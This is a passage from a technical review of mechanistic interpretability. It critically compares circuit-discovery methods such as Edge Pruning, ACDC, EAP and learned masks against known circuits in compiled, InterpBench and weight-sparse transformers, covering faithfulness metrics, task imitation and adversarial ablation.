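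Their main example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The first step gives each token a 1 if it is "x" and a 0 otherwise, and the second averages these numbers over the positions up to the current one. For the input x, a, c, x, the first step gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and the second gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler turns the first step into an MLP and the second into an attention head. Its transformers always start with an attention layer and alternate between attention and MLP layers, so it also adds two layers that do nothing, an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end. The main path of the true circuit therefore runs from the input through one MLP and one head to the output.

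The compiler stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream. This means the circuit is known with certainty, but it is also easier to find than one in a trained model. The idle layers output zeros, so zero ablation of their edges changes nothing. Each step of the program exists only once, so there is no backup route that a mask could find instead. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, object that most weights and activations in these models are zero, unlike those in trained networks, which makes the compiled models a doubtful basis for judging a method.

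### Edge Pruning on two compiled programs

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on the "x" program, which compiles to a two-layer transformer, and on a three-layer transformer that reverses a list. In both cases, the mask kept exactly the edges of the true circuit, though the two runs needed quite different settings.

| Setting | Fraction of "x" | Reverse a list |
|---|---|---|
| Target sparsity, edges | 0.92 | 1.02 |
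| Target sparsity, components | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Training steps | 720 | 6,000 |

Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble setting the learning rate of the sparsity penalty for the reversal program, because it was easy to remove too few edges or too many. Training for more steps solved the problem. Researchers can check whether a mask for a compiled program has too many edges by comparing it with the true circuit, but they can't do this for GPT-2 small. The result therefore shows that Edge Pruning can return the true circuit with suitable settings, but not that a researcher could recognise those settings without knowing the circuit.

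Two successes are also weak evidence about other programs. A method that recovers 22% of programs would recover two randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time, so a success rate as low as 22% is compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. Raising that lower limit to 90% would take 29 successes in a row. The two programs also weren't a random sample, since earlier tests of ACDC had already used both.

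The test also used zero ablation, whereas Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small replaces removed edges with signals from another prompt. The test supports the narrower claim that gradient descent on edge gates can find a small, unique circuit when all other edges are irrelevant. This is still useful, because a method that failed here would be hard to trust elsewhere.

### Circuits found by hand

For models trained on real text, the closest thing to a known circuit is one that researchers worked out by hand. Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning and ACDC with hand-found circuits for IOI and the later-year task. These circuits list the important components but not the edges between them, so the team counted a component as found if the mask kept at least one of its edges.

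They plotted receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which show the share of true components found against the share of other components wrongly included. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true component ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5 on average. Edge Pruning's AUROC was slightly higher than ACDC's on IOI and slightly lower on the later-year task.

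Edge Pruning was much more faithful than ACDC on both tasks but was not clearly better at finding the listed components. However, the lists are too weak a reference to settle which method found the better circuit. A component counts as found if it has even one edge in the mask, so a mask can match the list while connecting the components entirely wrongly. The IOI list covers only attention heads, so the comparison leaves out the MLPs. Bhaskar and colleagues add that researchers found these circuits by testing one ablation at a time, without considering how ablations interact. They recommend judging circuits by faithfulness instead of overlap, but that leaves open whether faithfulness identifies the right circuit.

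### Training a model to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted models with known circuits and more realistic weights. InterpBench contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which implement RASP programs and one a simplified IOI circuit. They trained each one by gradient descent to compute its answer in a prescribed way:

1. They assign each step of the known circuit to particular components of the new network.
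2. They run the known circuit on one input but replace the result of one step with its result on a second input. They make the same replacement in the assigned components of the network and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
3. They replace the output of a component that has no assigned step with its output on a second input, and penalise the network if its answer is no longer correct.
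4. They also train the network to give the right answer without any replacement.

Gupta and colleagues added the third step to an earlier method. Without it, components outside the circuit often had large effects on the output, even though the assigned components behaved correctly. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed every replacement test on validation inputs.

The resulting weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks. In the 11 cases tested, the models also respond to ablation more like ordinary networks than Tracr's models do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the models only as "claimed to be more realistic".

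Gupta and colleagues point out that the training still allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant to the output, because replacing the component's signal with one from another input leaves the constant in place. Zero ablation removes the constant, so even the true circuit may fail a test that uses it.

Several search methods were compared on the 16 models, including Subnetwork Probing, which trains a mask over either components or edges. ACDC was better than the component version of Subnetwork Probing at finding the true circuits (p ≈ 0.0004). This is evidence against masking whole components, though an edge mask like Edge Pruning's might do better. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

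### Ranking the true edges

For MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a simplified IOI circuit, closely following InterpBench. In this circuit, one step finds the repeated name, a second passes it on, and a third raises the scores of all the other names. Because they know which edges belong to the circuit, they can score each method's ranking of the edges by AUROC.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
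| EAP-IG, points between the two prompts' internal signals | 0.81 |
| EAP, average signals | 0.78 |
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.74 |
| EAP, signals from the twin prompt | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, points between the two prompts' input encodings | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

UGS has an AUROC of 0.74, meaning that it ranks a true edge above a false one 74% of the time. This is clearly better than chance, but the highest-ranked edges may still not form a good circuit. Suppose a model has 1,000 edges, of which 20 are true. On average, a true edge would have 26% of the 980 false edges, or about 255, ranked above it. Some true edges could still be near the top, but a circuit made of the 20 highest-ranked edges could miss most of the mechanism.

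Small differences in the table mean little. A random ranking should average 0.5, but the one here scored 0.44. In the example with 20 true edges, a random ranking's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the gap between UGS and the best method could also be mostly noise.

More surprisingly, exact edge patching ranked the true edges of the small model worse than chance, though it had the best CMD on GPT-2 IOI, at 0.02. This method ablates each edge in turn and measures the actual change in the logit difference, which EAP only estimates.

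The two scores come from different models, so we can't conclude from them alone that CMD rewards false circuits. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, the method's CMD was 0.49, so its success on GPT-2 didn't carry over to another language model either. Mueller and colleagues also used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and they note that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together. But too few examples should pull the AUROC toward 0.5, so they don't easily explain a score of 0.28. One possible cause is the sign of the scores. If the ranking puts negative effects last, any true edges that lower the logit difference end up at the bottom.

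Computing CMD and AUROC for the same rankings on the small model would test CMD directly. If methods with a low CMD also had a high AUROC, there would be more reason to trust CMD on models whose circuits are unknown.

The reference circuit may also be imprecise. In InterpBench's IOI model, each step of the circuit is assigned to a whole layer with four heads. If MIB's model uses the same assignment, training doesn't determine which of those heads perform the step. Some edges labelled as true might then carry no useful information, and a method would lose points for correctly ranking them low.

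### When a score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers can also use known circuits to test the scores themselves. Geng and colleagues ask whether faithfulness can be used to identify the better of two given circuits of the same size. They use ten InterpBench models and four tasks with circuits found by hand: IOI, the later-year task, Python documentation and forming acronyms.

Each circuit gets two scores. Its faithfulness F is the negative KL divergence from the intact model, averaged over 100 validation prompts. Its held-out agreement Q is the percentage of answers on 100 other prompts that match the intact model's. On the later-year task, Q instead counts valid answers, meaning years later than the one in the prompt. If B and W are circuits of equal size, F misranks them when

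Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

Geng and colleagues compute F under three kinds of ablation. But they always measure Q with signals from other prompts, using three replacement prompts for each test prompt.

They first made alternative circuits without any search method. They started from a reference circuit and replaced some of its components or edges, from a single one up to 75% of the total, with the same number from outside it. F misranked 3.7% of pairs of these edited circuits when the removed edges carried signals from other prompts, 8.3% when they carried average signals and 33.0% when they carried zeros.

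Some of the errors under zero ablation were very large. In one InterpBench model, the known circuit agreed with the intact model on 99.9% of answers, while thirty edited circuits that shared only a quarter of its edges agreed on 10.8% on average. Yet all 30 had a better F than the known circuit under zero ablation, and none did under either of the other ablations. A likely reason is that InterpBench's training allows constants outside the circuit, which zero ablation removes. Zero ablation is therefore a poor way to recognise the true mechanism in these models.

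### Misranking among the outputs of search methods

Geng and colleagues next ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, the edge version of Subnetwork Probing, 30 times on each of the 14 tasks. Every run used a different seed and had to return a circuit the same size as the reference. For pairs of circuits from the same method, the table shows the percentage that F misranked. "Prompt", "average" and "zero" are the signals on the removed edges.

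| Method | Language models: prompt | Average | Zero | InterpBench: prompt | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 29.5 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 51.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 38.9 |

With signals from other prompts, the learned masks had the lowest rate on the language models (13.2%) and the highest on InterpBench (16.2%). Neither figure is a good measure of the masks' quality. On the language models, Edge-SP's circuits had the highest average Q of the four methods on the later-year task (99.8%) and Python documentation (37.2%). They had the lowest on IOI (85.6%, compared with 98.1% for EAP-IG) and acronyms (33.1%, compared with at least 83% for every other method). Short training may have contributed to the low scores, since Edge-SP made at most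 300 updates, though each one used all 100 discovery prompts.

Some of Edge-SP's circuits for acronyms were far worse than others, which makes pairs easier to rank. F misranked only 6% of these pairs, compared with 20% on Python documentation. On InterpBench, the two circuits in a misranked Edge-SP pair differed in Q by only 0.12 percentage points on average. Each Q there covers 2,700 answers (100 prompts, nine positions and three replacement prompts), so the average difference was about three answers.

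Small differences account for most misrankings on the language models too. With signals from other prompts, F misranked 959 of the 5,316 pairs, or 18%. The median difference in Q among the misranked pairs was 0.67 points, and only 36 of them (0.7% of all pairs) differed by five points or more. If two circuits each disagree with the model on a different 2% of prompts, the standard error of the difference between their Q values is about two points with 100 test prompts. New test prompts could easily reverse a difference of 0.67 points, so F may have ranked some of these pairs correctly.

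Among language-model pairs that didn't tie on Q, F misranked 21% with signals from other prompts, 33% with average signals and 49% with zeros. A score unrelated to Q would misrank about half. Under zero ablation, the KL divergence was therefore no better than chance at predicting which circuit would agree with the model more often under the other ablation.

Changing the faithfulness formula made little difference. With signals from other prompts, scores based on logit differences misranked 16.4% of the language-model pairs and scores based on probability differences misranked 17.6%, both close to the rate for KL divergence.

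### Is the score wrong, or the standard?

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion, the problem described in the first section, where a circuit may score well because it suits the replacement signals. The worry is reasonable, but the headline range of 13.2% to 24.4% is weak evidence for it. In that column of the table, F and Q are both measured with the removed edges carrying signals from other prompts, so this altered context can't by itself explain why they disagree. They differ only in their prompts and in what they measure.

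F and Q can rank circuits differently because they measure different things. Suppose the intact model gives Mary a probability of 0.52 and John 0.48. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first circuit has a KL divergence of 0.002 but gives the wrong name the higher probability, while the second favors the right name with a divergence of 0.77. On prompts like this one, F ranks the first circuit higher and Q ranks the second higher, which counts as a misranking. But F's ranking is arguably better, because the first circuit reproduces the model's nearly even split and the second doesn't.

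In other cases Q is the better measure, for example when a circuit's KL divergence is high only because of words unrelated to the task. Which measure to use depends on whether the researcher wants the circuit to explain the whole output distribution or only the answer.

The comparisons with average signals and zeros do involve a change of context, and misranking is usually more common in them. They show that a circuit's rank depends on the ablation, but not which ablation gives the right order, because Q was itself measured under one of them. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q under zero ablation, many pairs might have counted as misranked by the other two versions of F instead.

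The main limit of Geng and colleagues' standard, which they acknowledge, is that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism. A misranking is therefore a failure to predict behaviour. The experiments with known circuits come closer to testing mechanisms, but they also use Q to judge which of two circuits is better, even when one is the known circuit.

### Restoring the intact model's signals

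To test their explanation more directly, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the search results. Each pair had to differ in Q by at least 0.5 points, and F had to rank the worse circuit higher on both the validation and held-out prompts. Half the pairs came from the language models and half from InterpBench.

They then changed the context without changing either circuit. They grouped the removed edges by the component that receives them and chose some groups at random. On those edges, they replaced the ablated signal with the one the intact model produces on the same prompt. For each pair, they tried ten random choices at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. They counted a case as repaired if, under one of these choices, the circuit with the higher original Q ranked higher by F on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts.

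Repairs succeeded in 96 of the 100 cases, including all 24 from Edge-SP. At the 5% level, they still succeeded in 60 cases, typically by restoring 17 edges into a single component. These results show that a few outside signals can determine which of two circuits looks more faithful. The held-out prompts also make it unlikely that the repairs merely fitted the validation prompts.

A high repair rate doesn't establish that restoring signals moves the ranking toward the right answer, because it could occur even if restoration only changed the ranking at random. The search allowed up to 50 attempts to reverse the order of two circuits. If restoring a random set of signals were equally likely to favour either circuit, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would favour the better one is 99.9%. The same restoration would probably have the same effect on held-out prompts, because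 the circuits and edges are unchanged.

A simple control would be to take 100 pairs that F ranks correctly and run the same search for restorations that make F prefer the worse circuit. Restoring signals would be a real correction if this search succeeded in only a few cases, but if it succeeded in most, the 96 repairs would show only that rankings are easy to change. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, and they didn't test whether the restored locations were specific or as few as possible.

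A restored signal can also supply a result that the circuit should compute itself. If the intact model has already identified the repeated name, passing that result into the circuit gives little evidence about whether the circuit could have found it. Geng and colleagues therefore treat restoration as a diagnostic tool, not as a new measure of faithfulness. They leave open how to isolate a circuit without disturbing it.

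### More than one right answer

Scoring a mask against one reference circuit assumes that only one circuit is correct. For compiled programs this is close to true, because each step exists only once. InterpBench's training also discourages alternatives by penalising any component outside the circuit that affects the output. GPT-2 small was trained without such a penalty, and the control experiments found very different circuits that scored similarly on the same task. A mask could differ from the hand-found IOI circuit because it is wrong, because the hand-found circuit is incomplete, or because the model has two ways to do part of the task.

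Redundancy makes edge-by-edge scoring unfair even when the reference is complete. Suppose two edges carry the same signal and the model needs only one of them. If the reference includes both, a mask that keeps one loses credit for missing the other, although the circuit works equally well. If the reference includes only one, a mask that keeps the other gets no credit for it. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by judging circuits on their answers, which allows for alternative circuits but also accepts those that produce the right answers through a mechanism the model doesn't use.

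The known mechanism isn't always the circuit that best reproduces the model's answers. On nine of the ten InterpBench models, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the intact model more often than the known circuit did, and on the tenth both matched the intact model on every answer. Edge-SP's circuits outperformed the known circuit on five of the ten. These circuits had the same number of edges as the known one, so those that outperformed it must have contained different edges.

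This could be task imitation, but it could also result from how Geng and colleagues represent the known circuits. InterpBench specifies which components to keep, so they included every outgoing edge of those components. In one model, this expanded the circuit from 30 listed edges to 587. Many of the extra edges may do nothing, so a search allowed 587 edges could keep the useful ones and fill the remaining places with edges from elsewhere in the model that have small effects. Counting how many of the 30 listed edges each discovered circuit contains would help distinguish the two explanations.

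Existing models with known circuits are least informative about backup mechanisms, because their builders try to ensure that only one set of components affects the answer. A harder benchmark would deliberately include both an active route and a backup route, like the toy model in the first section. Training masks on many such models and counting how often they keep the active route would directly measure how often a learned mask recovers the mechanism instead of imitating it.

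## Case study: pruned circuits in weight-sparse models

Compiled programs have known circuits, but their weights are unlike those of a trained model such as GPT-2 small, which has no known circuit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took another approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained a transformer language model on ordinary text while forcing most of its weights to be zero, which makes its circuits easier to read. They then trained masks to find the model's circuits for 20 small tasks.

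### Training the model and the mask

The weight-sparse models resemble GPT-2 in design and are trained on Python code. After each training step, all but the largest weights in each matrix are set to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary (dense) models of similar ability.

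A node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a component's reading from or writing to one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The mask has one entry per node, which applies to every prompt and every position. Training minimises

task loss + λ · (number of nodes kept),

where the task loss is the cross-entropy on the correct next token. The second term is an L0 penalty on the actual count of nodes, and the gates are exactly 0 or 1 throughout. Like DiscoGP, the method computes gradients as if each gate changed smoothly. Gao and colleagues also tried hard-concrete gates for pruning but couldn't beat this method with them. They use mean ablation, with each removed node fixed at its average activation over the pretraining text.

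After training, the researchers search for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. At that loss, the circuit gives the right answer an average probability of at least 86%. Because pruned models are often badly calibrated, they also fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's logits, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled. They tune the settings over 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

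Edge Pruning trains a circuit to match the intact model's output, but this objective rewards only correct answers. A circuit that computes them differently from the intact model scores just as well, and 256 runs give such a circuit many chances to appear.

### Sixteen times smaller

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted their training text equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task loss.

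Part of that difference may come from measuring circuit size in edges. If a circuit contains ten neurons and ten channels that they read from, a dense model has a non-zero weight for all 100 pairs, while a sparse model might have ten. The dense circuit would be ten times as large with the same number of nodes. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to read, but they don't show that the model uses fewer parts for the task.

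The circuit for closing a string in Python has 12 nodes and nine edges. The model has to close the string with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quote of either type. Another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second's to the end of the text, where it determines the closing quote. The circuit includes nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's channels to the rest of the network.

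### How OpenAI's team checked the circuits

Mean-ablating everything outside a circuit shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task. Gao and colleagues also tested necessity by ablating only the circuit's nodes in the intact model, which severely damaged the model's performance. For three tasks, they spent about a day per circuit working out what the nodes do and checking their descriptions by changing activations.

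The team's best evidence that a pruned circuit describes the intact model comes from predicting the model's mistakes. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. According to the team's analysis, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If the intact model works this way, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close too many on a flat list. The intact model made both mistakes.

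This test checks an unusually specific prediction on changed prompts. A circuit that merely imitated the task would be unlikely to predict where the intact model fails. But the team tested only one circuit this way, after simplifying it by hand and rescaling some of its nodes.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing. Mean ablation sets each node outside the circuit to its average value, whereas causal scrubbing requires that the node can take any value it had on other text. Causal scrubbing also requires that two activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because pushing a network into an unusual state should hurt performance much more often than it helps.

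That argument is reasonable for a randomly chosen set of removed nodes, but a trained mask isn't chosen at random. If a few sets of removals improve task performance, gradient descent will favour them, however rare they are.

### The replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with new models as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program and posted the results on LessWrong on 9 February 2026. The four models have two layers each and were trained on simple English stories. One is dense, and the other three keep between 1/64 and 1/500 of their weights.

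In the first task, the model continues a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the second, a simplified IOI task, it completes "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person named. In the third, it chooses between a full stop and a question mark.

Drori measures a circuit's size by its nodes, so sparse models can't have an advantage merely because they have fewer edges to count. Drori reproduced most of the original result. On the two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at equal task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of them did, and by a smaller margin. The number of non-zero weights varied between models, from 0.5 to 1.4 million, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of sparsity.

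Drori also found circuits that looked easy to interpret. However, further tests showed that some of them worked differently from the intact model.

Drori changed OpenAI's method by replacing removed nodes with zeros instead of averages, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. The failures below are therefore not direct evidence that OpenAI's mean-ablated circuits have the same faults.

### A nonsense task

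As a control, Drori kept the "he" or "she" prompts but changed the correct next word to "is" if the prompt had a man's name and "when" if it had a woman's, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". There is no reason to expect the intact model to do this. Yet a mask with about 30 nodes reached a task loss below 0.05, which means an average probability above 95% for the nonsense answer. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

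The result resembles the success of masks on random weights, but here the network has learned a language. It already has nodes that respond to men's and women's names, and the mask may have kept these along with some path from them to the new words. In that case, the part of the nonsense circuit that responds to names would be a real mechanism, and only the path to the new words would be spurious.

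The prompts also use only ten names, five for each gender, so a circuit can solve either task by sorting ten words into two groups. Specifying which 30 nodes to keep out of 20,000 takes about 320 bits, far more than the ten bits needed to record each name's group. A harder control would assign the names to two groups at random. If that task also needed about 30 nodes, the mask could build the rule without using the model's knowledge of gender.

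The nonsense task gives a baseline for circuit size. The search can find a 30-node circuit with low loss for a behaviour the model doesn't have, so a circuit like that would be weak evidence of a mechanism for a pronoun task this simple. A 10-node circuit is better evidence, but it can still misrepresent how the model does the task.

### Missing attention and changed roles

In the intact model, one attention head in the second layer attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" includes this head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the head's remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so their average over the sentence carries little except the name's gender.

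The circuit therefore correctly shows what the head copies but omits how the head finds it. The three-edge IOI circuit in GPT-2 small probably has a similar fault. Uniform attention isn't always a sign of imitation, though, and telling the difference requires checking the intact model. The head that counts brackets in OpenAI's model also averages over its context, and the intact model's mistakes on long lists confirm this.

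Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning:

| Node | In the circuit | In the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, IOI | Negative on women's names | Positive on men's names |
| Second-layer attention, IOI | Shows the first person's gender at the end of the sentence | Doesn't depend on the first person there |
| Second-layer MLP, punctuation | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Doesn't distinguish questions at the end of the sentence |

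The first node is the least worrying. Its activation is higher for men's names than for women's in both the circuit and the intact model, so later nodes could use the difference in much the same way. The other two are clear cases of task imitation, because each directly affects the circuit's answer by carrying information that it doesn't carry at that position in the intact model.

Comparing the same node's activations in two runs was enough to find these differences, and doing this for every node in a small circuit is practical.

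### A mask that learns the wrong rule

The test on changed prompts used the simplified IOI task and the model with 3,072 residual channels. In every discovery prompt, the two people had opposite genders. Two rules then give the right answer. The matching rule uses the pronoun for the first person's gender, and the opposite rule uses the pronoun for the gender that the second person doesn't have. They disagree once both people have the same gender:

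| Prompt | Matching rule | Opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
| when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her | her |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | her |
| when rita was at the house, mia hugged | her | him |

Drori measured the probability of the right pronoun, counting only "him" and "her". The intact model averaged 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts. Drori then trained 100 masks with different random starting values and data orders, and kept the 77 with a task loss below 0.15.

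On same-gender prompts, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near 0, so they strongly favoured the wrong pronoun, as a circuit following the opposite rule would. A circuit that used neither name would give the right pronoun a probability of about 0.5. Other seeds produced circuits that did generalise, although the settings were the same and all the retained circuits had met the same limit on loss.

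This is distribution overfitting in a trained language model, much like the first-name route in the toy model, so testing on new opposite-gender prompts couldn't have revealed it.

Drori concludes that the intact model must have been using the matching rule. Its high score on same-gender prompts supports this, but it may also use the opposite rule a little, which would explain why it does better when the genders differ. As a rough illustration, treat each average as a single prediction. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.81 correspond to logit differences of 2.09 and 1.45. If the matching rule contributes a and the opposite rule contributes b, then

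a + b = 2.09 and a − b = 1.45,

so a = 1.77 and b = 0.32. A circuit with only the opposite rule would need a logit difference of about 1.82 to reach a loss of 0.15, nearly six times what the rule contributes here. The mask could then have found something real but minor and made it look like the whole mechanism.

With these numbers, a necessity test would help. Removing the opposite rule from the intact model would lower the model's probability on opposite-gender prompts only from 0.89 to 0.85, while removing the matching rule would lower it to 0.58. In practice, though, the two rules may share the nodes that detect gender, in which case removing either circuit could seriously impair the model.

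### How normalisation and zeros shrink a circuit

Layer normalisation is one way a circuit can amplify a small signal. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before computing the logits. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the stream, so the stream shrinks, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges whatever is left.

Suppose ten nodes each write 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and the stream's size is 2. Dividing their combined signal by that size gives 1.0/2 = 0.5. A circuit that keeps only two of the nodes writes 0.2. If the stream's size has also fallen, to 0.4, the result is still 0.5, even though those two nodes supply only a fifth of the signal in the intact model.

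To prevent this, Drori froze the normalisation by running the intact model first on each batch of prompts, then using its divisors in the circuit. In the example, the two nodes would give only 0.2/2 = 0.1, so the circuit would need more of the other eight nodes. As expected, frozen normalisation led to much larger circuits at the same task loss.

Freezing normalisation didn't reliably lead to better circuits. Circuits found with frozen normalisation did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggests that the tuning may be to blame, since one search chose the settings for all 100 runs in each case. Lucky or unlucky settings would then affect every seed.

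Freezing stops a circuit from exaggerating a weak signal, but another, simpler reason not to expect it to fix the problem completely is that opposite-gender prompts still fit both rules. A mask that keeps enough nodes can reach a low loss with either rule.

Zero ablation probably makes circuits smaller partly through the same effect. Under mean ablation, every removed node still adds its average value to the residual stream. This keeps the stream larger and may bias it towards one answer, and a small circuit has to overcome both. Zero ablation removes these contributions. For choosing between "he" and "she", Drori needed about 100 nodes with mean ablation and about 10 with zero ablation, and came to think the larger circuits might have been more faithful.

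A comment under the post refers to "our experiments" and is the closest thing to a reply from OpenAI's team. The commenter was surprised by the result on zero ablation, because they had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits, but called the evidence on attention patterns and changed roles very crisp. The two sets of models differ in depth, training text and tasks, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Repeating the same-gender test with mean ablation on both sets of models would show whether the faults come mainly from zero ablation.

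### Do the same edges matter to the circuit and the model?

Edge Pruning did better in Bhaskar and colleagues' edge-removal check. Every edge that mattered to GPT-2 small also mattered to the circuit, and the effects of removing an edge from each rose together almost linearly.

This is evidence that the circuits aren't made of parts the model ignores. But the check covers only edges the mask kept, so it can't detect a missing attention pattern. An edge can also matter in both the circuit and the full model while carrying different information in each, like the nodes that changed roles.

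Drori also ran the converse test, counting how many of the intact model's 20 or so most important nodes each circuit contained. Every circuit examined scored poorly. Many of the missing nodes had no clear meaning and were active on most text. Drori suspects that they only keep later activations in their normal range, as a constant would. If so, a circuit could leave them out and still describe the interesting part of the computation.

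Edge Pruning's better result might come from matching the model's whole output, from replacing pruned activations with activations from other prompts instead of zeros, or from masking edges instead of nodes. The two studies differ in all three, so we can't tell from comparing them which one matters.

### Ablation chosen by an adversary

In another comment on the post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition argues that, in large networks generally, a search can find removals that would each do damage alone but whose effects cancel out, leaving the right answer. Removing everything outside the circuit at once tests only that one combination.

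The proposed remedy is to let the removed nodes partly return. Let S be the set of nodes kept, and give every other node a number r between 0 (fully removed) and 1 (fully restored). Ordinary pruning looks for the S with the lowest loss when every r is 0. Adversarial pruning solves

min over S of ( max over r of loss(S, r) ),

so S has to work even under the most harmful combination of removals and restorations. A cheaper version draws r at random.

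In the toy model, the two-edge first-name route is perfectly faithful on ABBA prompts when everything else is set to zero. An adversary would restore only the cancelling component, which would subtract the route's contribution and reduce the logit difference from 3 to 0. The adversary might even make the backup route fail by restoring just enough of the repetition route to suppress the backup without producing an answer. That would work only if the suppressing signal comes from an early part of the repetition route.

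Random restoration can miss such cases. If a circuit fails only when ten particular nodes are restored together, and each node is restored half the time, random draws find the failure once in 1,024 tries on average. An adversary can search for it by gradient ascent.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed this idea in a different method. They split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into many simple pieces and estimate which pieces matter on each input. They require every set of pieces that includes the important ones to reproduce the model's output. Their previous method tested random partial removals, while the new one chooses them adversarially. In the post introducing the paper, they report that the adversary seemed important for identifying which pieces affect the output, and say this casts some doubt on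 most other methods for finding subnetworks, including those that use random ablation.

Their model is dense, and they mask pieces of weight matrices instead of nodes. The result therefore supports the idea but doesn't show that adversarial masks would pass the same-gender test.

The approach also has limits. An adversary with too much freedom can break a faithful circuit by combining small, meaningless signals to suit each input. The comment therefore recommends restricting the adversary to one pattern of removals per batch. Gradient ascent may miss the worst pattern, so surviving the attack doesn't prove that a circuit is faithful. Some patterns also put the network in states it never enters in ordinary use.

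A circuit that captures a true mechanism can also fail. If a toy circuit contains only the repetition route, the adversary can restore the first-name route without the cancelling component. The logit difference then rises to 6 on ABBA prompts and falls to 0 on BABA prompts. The circuit passes only if it also includes the cancelling component. Including it describes the model more fully but makes the circuit larger, so researchers would have to remeasure the size advantage of weight-sparse models.

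### Testing single weights without pruning

Drori's results concern the pruning method and provide little evidence about whether sparse training makes a model easier to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by removing one MLP weight at a time and leaving the rest of the model intact. A language model then looks at where the predictions changed most and writes a short rule for when the weight matters.

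To score the rule, they remove the weight at every position except where the rule applies. If removing it everywhere raises the loss by 0.010, and keeping it where the rule applies limits the rise to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. They also keep the weight only where the rule doesn't apply, which should recover little. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and if it applies to no more than half of all positions.

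The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights with a passing rule. For the last column, the average score over ten new samples of text had to pass reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

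The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. The sparse model's rate was 1.6 times the dense model's on the text used to write the rules, and more than six times as high on the strictest test. Held-out data changed the size of the result considerably because most of the apparent successes in the dense models came from rules that failed on new text.

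These rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes or how it works with other weights. Even in OpenAI's sparse model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no rule that passed the strictest test.
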